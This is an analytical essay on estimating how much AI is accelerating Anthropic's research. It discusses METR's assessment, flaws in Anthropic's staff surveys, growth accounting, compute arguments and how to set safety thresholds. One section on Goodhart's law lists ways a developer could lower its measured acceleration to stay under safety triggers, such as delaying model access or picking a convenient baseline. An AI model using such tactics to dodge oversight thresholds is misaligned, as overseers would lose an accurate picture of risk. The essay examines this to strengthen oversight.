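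Kwa's formula provides a rough check. In the quarter when the poll was taken, code output was 5.8 times the baseline. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every line was as useful as before, an uplift of 4 would require researchers to have become 2.8 times as productive at everything else, since √(5.8 × 2.8) is about 4. That would be a large gain for reading results, planning experiments and attending meetings, though not impossible.

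Anthropic has relied on a much smaller survey, about a different question, for a formal safety decision. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

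The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, but not those who gave the lowest answer, and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but had only summaries of these conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and in its original review, METR criticised Anthropic for counting this person as a no. Anthropic had also told respondents that the survey was one of its main ways of deciding whether the model needed a stricter level of safeguards, and had labelled the key table as covering capabilities that "we don't expect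 to see".

These flaws would tend to make the model look less capable, while staff estimates of their own speedup tend to make AI look more useful. A company therefore can't correct all its surveys by dividing the answers by a standard factor. For surveys about uplift, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than those doing the work.

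METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field. It also objected that the survey asked only about replacing researchers, because AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing any.

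## How much of a speedup is due to AI

A company that knew its researcher uplift exactly would still not know how much of its acceleration comes from AI. While its researchers adopt AI, it is usually also hiring people, buying chips and changing its training methods, and each of these can speed up progress. Economists use growth accounting to divide growth among such causes. They calculate how much each measured input contributed and treat the rest as unexplained, so the result depends on how well they measured the inputs.

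### Growth accounting and the residual

Robert Solow set out the method in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). In its simplest form,

growth of output = *a* × growth of labour + (1 − *a*) × growth of capital + residual.

The weight *a* is the exponent on labour in a Cobb-Douglas function. Economists usually set it to workers' share of national income, about two-thirds. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, labour by 1% and capital by 3%. Labour then accounts for 0.67 percentage points of growth and capital for 1 point. The remaining 1.33 points are the residual, or growth in total factor productivity.

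Solow found that output per hour of work in the United States roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that extra capital explained only about an eighth of the increase. He called the rest technical change, but warned that the term covered anything that let the same inputs produce more, including better education. A year earlier, Moses Abramovitz had found a similarly large unexplained share and called it a measure of our ignorance.

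In *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967), Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued that most of the residual came from badly measured inputs. With conventional measures, labour and capital explained 52% of the growth in private US output from 1945 to 1965. They then weighted workers by education and equipment by the cost of a year's use, corrected the prices of investment goods, and allowed for machines running longer hours. With these changes, labour and capital explained 97% of the growth.

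Jorgenson and Griliches overcorrected for how heavily machines were used. They estimated running hours from electric motors in manufacturing and applied the result much more widely. After Edward Denison criticised this, they reduced the correction, and a sizeable residual returned. The size of the residual had changed twice because of how inputs were measured, with no change in the economy itself.

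An AI developer can use the same method to explain an acceleration. The inputs have to be measured relative to their old trend, because ideas get harder to find and the usual growth in staff and compute only kept the old pace steady. With the exponents that Greenblatt proposed for research labour and experiment compute,

ln(acceleration) = 0.55 × ln(extra labour) + 0.45 × ln(extra compute) + residual.

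Suppose a developer's algorithms improve twice as fast as before. It has 1.2 times as many researchers and 1.3 times as much experiment compute as it would have had on the old trend, and it credits AI with the rest of the speedup. It then finds three errors. The new researchers are more senior than average, so labour is really 1.4 times the trend. Engineers have learned to get more useful work out of each chip, so compute is really 1.6 times the trend. Some of the benchmark gains came from training on similar tasks, so algorithms are really improving 1.7 times as fast as before.

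| | Explained by labour and compute | Left over for AI |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 31% | 69% |
| After correcting labour | 44% | 56% |
| After correcting compute as well | 57% | 43% |
| After correcting the acceleration as well | 75% | 25% |

AI's apparent share falls from 69% to 25%, although nothing about the AI has changed. Anyone who attributes the leftover speedup, or residual, to AI also attributes every measurement error to it. The residual can also understate AI's contribution, for example if half of the new chips sit idle or new staff spend months learning the job. Even with perfect measurements, the residual would include the effects of lucky discoveries, better management and new training methods that people found without AI.

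A better approach is to look for direct evidence of what AI does, and then check whether the contributions of AI and the other inputs add up to the acceleration. This requires access to a company's internal records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had such access for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's longer list of what it reviewed, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

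METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3x or 3x. The benchmark evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

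The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' models a poor basis for comparison.

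Allowing for one large jump with Anthropic's Mythos models would lower the estimated acceleration without removing it. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a jump rather than a change of pace. Unreleased models make that harder to argue, because they continue the steeper trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model refit METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the slope changed ten weeks after the jump.

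METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Some of the interviews support a large role for AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that AI had led people to test far more ideas, including some that once seemed not worth a day or two of coding. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. dprkay points out that a third researcher favored a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

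### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

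Bot Mutiny reports that the removed material included key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also redacted. Readers can therefore partly examine the 1.9 figure but can't check the 80% figure.

There are reasons to trust METR's assessment. METR saw far more than any other outsider, and it published criticism of the redactions even though it acknowledges that doing so could lead companies to deny it access in future. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. However, Anthropic dropped a planned check before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have covered how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, and changes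 in the use of compute are one of the main rival explanations for the speedup.

The result also surprised people who forecast AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that even their most aggressive forecast from the summer gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as METR's figures imply. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, according to Mowshowitz. Either the forecasters' models of AI research were badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the published evidence isn't strong enough to rule out the second possibility.

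### What 80% of an acceleration means

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. This matches assigning AI 80% of the doubling in logarithms, so that AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15. If 80% is instead AI's share of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.8.

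The difference between 1.7 and 1.8 is small compared with the uncertainty in the doubling itself. With an 80% share in logarithms, AI's part is 1.23 if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3. The ambiguity matters more when estimating how much slower Anthropic would be without AI. In the multiplicative version, removing AI would lower the pace from 2 to 1.15, eliminating 85% of the extra progress even though AI's share is 80%.

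METR's judgments about timing are also hard to reconcile with a constant doubled pace since October 2025. Kwa's figures suggest that AI could not have caused a doubling that early. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Kwa's simplest formula converts this to an uplift of 1.6, and in Greenblatt's model, that uplift makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If the pace had already doubled by then, AI accounted for only about a quarter of the increase on a log scale.

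If AI explains 80% a year later and the pace is the same, the other causes must have faded almost exactly as fast as AI's help grew. This could have happened if Anthropic gained a lot at first from catching up with OpenAI in training reasoning models, as nostalgebraist suspects, and then had less left to gain. A simpler explanation is that the pace kept rising through the year and the straight line averages over the change. dprkay favours a version of this, with an acceleration of around 1.5 for much of 2026 and around 2 more recently. We can't tell from the AECI data which explanation is right, because they cover few models and the scores are uncertain.

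### Tadepalli's objection

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Tadepalli argues that AI gives a company a reason to buy more experiment compute, and that much of the speedup attributed to AI therefore comes from compute.

Suppose researchers become twice as fast. If the company leaves its experiment compute unchanged, it has twice as many ideas to test per chip, so an extra chip becomes more valuable. The company should then add chips until an extra one is again worth only what it costs. If that cost stays constant and the pace of research depends on labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, the company stops when it has doubled its compute, because that restores the original ratio of ideas to chips.

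With an uplift of *U* and *U* times as much compute, the pace rises by

*U*^0.55 × *U*^0.45 = *U*.

In logarithms, the faster researchers contribute 55% of this gain and the extra compute 45%. Under these assumptions, dividing METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 0.55 × 80% = 44% of the acceleration to AI and 0.45 × 80% = 36% to compute. The remaining 20% is still due to factors unrelated to AI.

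Some of the interviews fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, quotes a researcher at Anthropic who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR had reported no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year, but Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding more compute.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the cost of compute is constant. A company can buy more chips, or take them from training and from serving customers. Both become more expensive the more compute it adds, since suppliers have limited stock and the company gives up its least valuable uses of compute first. The table shows how this changes the split, assuming the same production function and that each unit of progress is worth the same amount to the company.

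| Cost of an extra chip each time compute doubles | Extra compute if researchers become 4 times as fast | AI's share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 times | 55% |
| 1.5 times as high | 2.0 times | 72% |
| 2 times as high | 1.6 times | 78% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.5 times | 81% |
| 4 times as high | 1.3 times | 85% |

Barlark reports that Tadepalli accepts this limit and calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. If labour and compute are complements, so that one can't easily replace the other, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold. This is because a company with many untested ideas then gains more from extra compute and buys more despite the price.

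The objection also fails if Anthropic could not adjust fast enough. If METR's 80% already excludes compute bought because of AI, the extra compute contributed at most the other 20%, and less if hiring or new training methods also contributed. By Tadepalli's calculation, Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic adjusted so little, because where to use compute is one of the most important decisions an AI developer makes.

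A fixed budget would be a more serious problem for the argument. With a Cobb-Douglas function, a company with a fixed research budget should spend 45% of it on compute however fast its researchers are, so uplift gives it no reason to move money from staff to chips. Equal scaling therefore requires a larger total budget. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so more money was clearly available. But the argument depends on whether experiment compute grew faster than its earlier trend, and Anthropic has not published that.

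A higher exponent on labour would also raise AI's share of the speedup. Barlark reports that Tadepalli rejects a split as extreme as 90 to 10, because AI companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. A company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent, which would put labour's exponent below 0.55. But spending shares reflect what a company gains from hiring more people, while Greenblatt's exponent describes the larger gain from making the same people faster. Labour's exponent could therefore be higher than its share of spending suggests, though probably not as high as 0.9.

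Tadepalli's calculation shows that experiment compute could easily account for a third of the speedup, but not that it did, because the calculation is based on what a company ought to buy rather than what Anthropic bought. The quickest way to find out would be to compare Anthropic's records of experiment compute from before and after October 2025.

### Direct and total effects

METR and Tadepalli may agree about the facts. According to Barlark, Tadepalli's charitable reading is that METR credited AI with the effects of the extra compute because that compute became useful only once AI had made researchers faster. Whether it is right to credit AI this way depends on which effect of AI someone wants to measure.

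The direct effect is the change in pace that AI causes while experiment compute stays at the level it would have had without AI. The total effect also includes the change in pace from any compute the company adds because of AI. For example, if researchers become twice as fast and the company responds by doubling its experiment compute, any speedup from the added compute is part of the total effect but not the direct effect.

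| Pace of algorithmic progress | Old amount of compute | Twice as much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 1.37 |
| With AI | 1.46 | 2 |

AI's direct effect raises the pace from 1 to 1.46, and its total effect raises it from 1 to 2. AI accounts for 55% of the speedup in the direct calculation and all of it in the total one. If the AI stopped working tomorrow and the company kept its chips, the pace would fall from 2 to 1.37, not to the old pace of 1.

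Ordinary growth accounting has the same problem. Better technology makes investment more profitable, so companies install more machines, and economists attribute the resulting growth to capital. Charles Hulten pointed out in 1975 that the residual therefore understates how much growth depends on technology. If capital has a weight of one-third, technology that raises productivity by 1% a year eventually raises output per worker by 1.5% a year. The residual includes only the 1%, even though output per worker would not have kept growing without better technology.

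A government considering a limit on experiment compute needs to know the direct effect. In the example, returning to the old amount of compute would lower the pace from 2 to 1.46. Someone who credited the whole doubling to AI might conclude that such a limit would achieve nothing. The direct effect also matters for assessing the fear that AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips.

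The total effect is better for judging what would have happened if AI had never become useful for research. Forecasters also need it if they expect companies to keep buying more compute in response to better AI, because a forecast based only on the direct effect would then be too low.

Even the total effect of research automation should include only the compute that a company added because its researchers had more experiments to run. Anthropic, for example, pays for part of its compute by selling access to Claude. Without Claude, it would have had less money and fewer chips, but this would be equally true if none of its own researchers used AI. The total effect should also exclude compute that a company buys because investors offered it more money or because a competitor bought more.

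It is hard even for the company to separate these reasons, because a single order of chips may serve several purposes. Budget documents might help if they show that teams asked for more compute after adopting AI agents. But a company may order chips a year ahead because it expects its researchers to become faster, in which case the order comes before the uplift.

### Cotra's reverse calculation

All of these estimates start with an acceleration and divide it among causes. Cotra instead asks how large the researcher uplift must be if AI caused the doubling, and compares that with the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff.

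1. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and experiment compute, which Cotra treats as about equally important. Each then has an exponent of 0.5, so with fixed compute the uplift has to be the square of the factor from the first step, or about 4 to 9.
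3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes a growing uplift. After several months, Cotra estimates, the uplift would have to be about 10.

This is a serial uplift, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions in the second step.

| How much faster algorithms must improve | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.5 | Labour exponent 0.7 | Compute grows as much as uplift |
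|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 2.5 times | 21 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 39 | 9 | 4.8 | 3 |

The last column applies Tadepalli's assumption that experiment compute rises in step with uplift. Under that assumption, researchers need to be only two to three times as fast, because the extra compute provides the rest of the speedup.

The correction in the third step depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Suppose that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, but have been improving two to three times as fast as usual for six months. With a β of 0.2, as for chips, the required uplift rises from 4 to 5 if progress has been twice as fast, and from 9 to 14 if it has been three times as fast. With a β of 1, it rises to 12 and 81 respectively. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore fits a field where ideas are only slowly getting harder to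 find, or an acceleration that began recently.

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in October, in which employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the company's best internal model made them. Brinsa reports that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The polls have the usual weaknesses of self-reported speed, and people who like AI may be more likely to vote.

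The AECI and the staff polls both point to an uplift well above 2, which is some evidence that AI has a large effect. They are separate measurements made by very different methods, so an error in the AECI would not automatically appear in the polls. If staff had reported an uplift of 1.3, it would be hard to believe that AI had doubled the company's pace.

But the calculation can match almost any large number. Redwood Research explains that in Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 4 makes overall progress 1.75 times as fast, which is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. So if the polls had given 4 instead of 12, they would have seemed to confirm METR's estimate just as well. The March poll about Mythos Preview did give a median of 4, while Greenblatt's best guess for the true uplift was about 1.55.

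Running the calculation forwards is a stricter test. In the same model, an uplift of 12 makes algorithms improve 3.9 times as fast and overall progress 2.9 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This is above METR's central estimate, but within the range that would not have surprised METR. Kwa's estimate of 2.5, which covers only coding agents and an earlier quarter, makes overall progress 1.4 times as fast, which is about half of the doubling on a log scale.

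If researchers were 12 times as fast, as the staff figure implies, and Anthropic had increased its experiment compute by as much, algorithms would also be improving about 12 times as fast, which is far above any estimate. So either the staff overstate their uplift, or experiment compute has grown much less than uplift, or ideas have very quickly become harder to find. The first explanation would make Tadepalli's smaller share for AI more plausible, while under the second, METR's 80% could be close to a direct effect.

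Above all, agreement between the two figures cannot show that AI caused the acceleration, because Cotra's calculation assumes that it did. If Anthropic's models had improved twice as fast purely because people found a better way to train them, the same calculation would still give an uplift of about 10, and staff who were enthusiastic about AI might still report 12. To test whether AI was the cause, Anthropic could give its newest internal model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others, then compare how much each group's discoveries improve the company's models. This would measure AI's direct effect if the teams with the newer model had the same experiment compute as before, and its total effect if they could request more.

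## Using an acceleration estimate to trigger obligations

METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. A forecaster can consider each of those values, but a company whose safety duties start at 2 has to decide whether it has reached that threshold. Small differences near 2 then matter a great deal, and the company producing the estimate has an interest in the result.

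### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control. British officials had relied on a stable link between interest rates and the amount of money people held, but the link then failed. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, made the more general point that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

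A 2010 reform in Italy provided a test of this. It required most scientists who wanted to become professors to clear numerical thresholds for publications and citations. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich's *Citation Gaming Induced by Bibliometric Evaluation* (2019) found that Italian papers then began to get an unusually large share of their citations from other Italian papers. The paper attributes this to scientists citing themselves more and colleagues citing each other. These extra citations would have made Italian research look more influential even if it had not improved.

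Unlike the Italian scientists, who wanted to be above the threshold, an AI developer that faces expensive duties at an acceleration of 2 would rather be below it, although it may also want to look fast to investors and recruits. The developer could raise or lower several of the measures without falsifying anything or changing the actual pace of its research.

A company could lower its measured acceleration without slowing its research by changing when employees get a new model. According to Brinsa, METR placed unreleased models on its timeline by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. dprkay reads the recent trend in METR's chart as 29 AECI points a year, which is 1.9 times the old pace of about 15. If a company gave its newest model to a small research team on schedule but to everyone else two months later, the latest 29 points would appear to have taken 14 months instead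 of 12, and the measured acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. The research might even go faster, because the team that needed the model most would have it before everyone else.

The company could also pick a convenient baseline. A rate of 29 points a year is 1.6 times as fast as an earlier period's 18 points a year, but 2.4 times as fast as a period with 12. Regrouping a list of research tasks changes the share of tasks that AI leads, and Kaplan has described how easily a developer could worsen its pretraining loss.

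A good measure can become unreliable once somebody attaches a penalty to it. Anthropic does not reward its staff for how many lines of code they write, so they have little reason to pad the count. If obligations began when code output reached ten times its old level, managers could stay under the limit by keeping throwaway scripts out of the main codebase, which would lower the count without changing how anyone works.

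Timed trials on a fixed task are harder to manipulate, at least if an outsider chooses the task and the participants. They measure only a small part of the research, though, so a company would still need an index of overall progress.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much wording matters when an estimate is close to the threshold. The report assesses the dangers of the company's models as of July 15. Its public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

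Anthropic gave METR a private version that was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

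The public version did include a warning that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. But a company with an acceleration of 1.2 could also have written that it had not reached a factor of 2, so readers could not have known how close Anthropic was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

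These positions can be reconciled by considering how likely a doubling must be to meet the threshold. If Anthropic's estimate was just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 was below one half. Anthropic was therefore right to say that it had not reached the threshold if the rule requires a doubling to be more likely than not, but it had reached the threshold if the rule requires only a serious possibility. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not specify how likely a doubling must be, since its word "plausible" applies only to whether AI is the cause.

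Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees the policy, responded to METR's findings on X. In the post that Brinsa quotes, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". That is a reasonable description of the evidence, but applying a threshold of exactly 2 still requires an estimate of the speedup.

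### Choosing a decision rule

We can use METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9, with its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, to see what different rules would do. To do this, we treat the interval as a statement about probabilities, though strictly it is not one. If we put half of the probability on each side of 1.9 and assume bell-shaped tails on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true acceleration exceeds 2.

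The table compares four rules, assuming that the width of the interval is always the same proportion of the estimate. A false alarm means that the duties begin when the true acceleration is only 1.5, and a miss means that they don't begin when it is 2.5.

| Duties begin if | Result at 1.9 | Lowest estimate that triggers duties | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lower bound reaches 2 | No | 2.53 | Under 1% | 54% |
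| the central estimate reaches 2 | No | 2.00 | 1% | 13% |
| the chance of exceeding 2 is at least 25% | Yes | 1.75 | 10% | 4% |
| the upper bound reaches 2 | Yes | 1.36 | 69% | Under 1% |

The same data therefore trigger the obligations in two cases and not in the other two. Using the seemingly neutral central estimate makes misses much more common than false alarms here, because the interval extends further above the estimate than below it. Using the upper bound would almost never miss an acceleration of 2.5, but it would impose the obligations on most companies whose acceleration was 1.5.

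Which error is worse depends on the duties. If *p* is the chance that the acceleration exceeds 2, *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of a miss, then the duties should begin when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The duties should begin at 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and at 25% if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. At METR's 40%, imposing the duties makes sense if a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

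Anthropic's planned measures include security research, central logs, tests of its models and published reports. A false alarm would lead the company to use money and staff time on work that is useful anyway, while a miss would leave it developing AI at twice the old pace with safeguards meant for slower progress. A trigger at 25% or even lower is therefore easy to defend for these duties. It is harder to defend for a duty to stop development, because a false alarm could delay the company by months and let a less careful competitor take the lead.

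A company can therefore attach light duties to a low probability and demanding ones to a high probability. Anthropic notes in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards. People would also have less reason to argue over estimates close to a threshold, such as 1.97 when the threshold is 2, because crossing any single threshold would change less.

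The 40% is uncertain because it doesn't account for uncertainty about which models and methods to use. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. If the interval around 1.4 has the same proportions, the chance of exceeding 2 is only 4%. Someone who considered the two analyses equally credible would average the probabilities to 22%, just below a 25% trigger. METR's overall judgment, which also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, was centred on 2, so it implies roughly even odds of exceeding 2. A policy that uses a probability has to specify who combines such analyses, because otherwise the company can pick the one it prefers.

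The rule also affects how hard a company tries to measure its own progress. If duties begin only when the lower bound reaches 2, a company with poor data may never trigger them because its interval is wide. Under a rule based on the upper bound, the same company triggers them early and can end them only by producing better evidence.

### What statistical agencies do

Governments have long attached obligations to statistics. Countries in the European Union are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP, and each country's own statisticians supply the figures. In October 2009, Greece revised its deficit for 2008 from 5.0% of GDP to 7.7%, and its forecast for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%. The European Commission blamed weak accounting and political interference. The next year, the EU gave its statistical office, Eurostat, wider powers to inspect the accounts behind such figures.

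Statistical agencies have several habits that guard against this, and an AI developer could copy most of them.

Definitions should stay fixed, or at least change openly. A statistical agency that adopts a new method normally announces it in advance and recalculates the old figures, so that nobody mistakes the change for real growth. Anthropic's threshold has changed repeatedly. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, the company split an earlier version of the threshold into two levels in March 2025, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. Between February 24 and July 8, 2026, it issued five versions of the whole policy, the last one a week before the date the August report covers.

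Anthropic explains the changes, and the August report has a section on the updated threshold. Rewriting a vague definition can improve it. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, any leading developer would change the threshold or find a way around it. He wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a company is close to triggering it. A company could partly address this concern by reporting its status under both the old and new definitions for a year after each change.

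Even if the definitions stay fixed, the tests have to change, because models soon reach the maximum scores. Price statisticians face a similar problem when products disappear from shops. They decide beforehand how to replace missing products, and a developer could do the same for benchmarks.

Agencies also label early figures as provisional and publish revisions. The US government releases its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then two more as better data arrive. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration have changed too. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, to about 1.7 in the one for a Haiku model, to METR's 1.9. Adding internal models explains the last step, but an outsider can't tell how much of the earlier change came from new data, a different method or a pace that was still rising. A table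 of each edition's estimates for the same months would separate these causes.

A provisional figure should be stated with its range, because people repeat the central number. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the pace as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" but leaves out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

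A national statistician's independence is harder to copy. The statistician works for the government but usually has legal protection from ministers who dislike a figure. Anthropic's estimates come from employees of the company that would have to meet the obligations. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of its own assessment.

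### Delay and leading indicators

A company can't measure how fast its models are improving from a single day's data. Suppose its models used to gain 15 points a year on an index and now gain 30. The company measures its best model every two months, and each score has a random error of about 2 points. Even if it knows the old pace exactly, it needs a long time to estimate the new one precisely.

| Months of data at the new pace | 95% range for the acceleration | Ordinary progress made meanwhile |
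|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 to 2.7 | 1 year |
| 12 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 2 years |
| 18 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 3 years |

Averaging over a long period also produces an outdated estimate if the pace keeps changing. For example, if the acceleration rises steadily from 1 to 3 over a year, the average for that year is 2, but the current value at the end of the year is 3.

Publication adds more delay. The August report covered models up to July 15, and METR's review appeared on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. A company working at twice the old pace makes more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time. Brinsa points out that this delay matters more when a model helps build its successor, since the next model may exist before outsiders learn about the last one.

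Economists also have trouble identifying recessions promptly. The committee that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. To speed up the government's response, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that it automatically send people money when unemployment, measured as a three-month average, rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. This rule would have triggered payments within a few months of the start of earlier recessions. But in the summer of 2024 unemployment met the condition and no recession followed. Acting on an early signal means accepting some false alarms, which is reasonable if the response is cheap or easy to reverse.

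For AI research, a leading indicator would measure what models can do before they have had time to change the pace of research. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) asked the company to publish more evidence of this kind. The August report contains an example. Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, an index of general ability. That is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. But on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mowshowitz reports 62.8% for Model 2 and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 may therefore be much better at research, which the AECI alone would barely have shown.

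Such a test is also imprecise. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on it, higher than Mythos 5, although the two are similar overall. Nobody has yet shown how many points on this test correspond to a given acceleration. The test is better for deciding when to measure more closely than for deciding whether progress has doubled.

### How other thresholds differ

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) both include acceleration among their triggers. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a research note from the institute Forethought, proposes a more detailed rule.

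| | Acceleration that triggers duties | Baseline | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2, for overall capabilities | Fastest earlier stretch | More security, monitoring and reporting |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | 5, sustained for several months | 2024 | Halt development until it has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Tighter security for models |
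| Davidson | 2, for software alone | 2020–2023 | Pause unless strong protections are in place |

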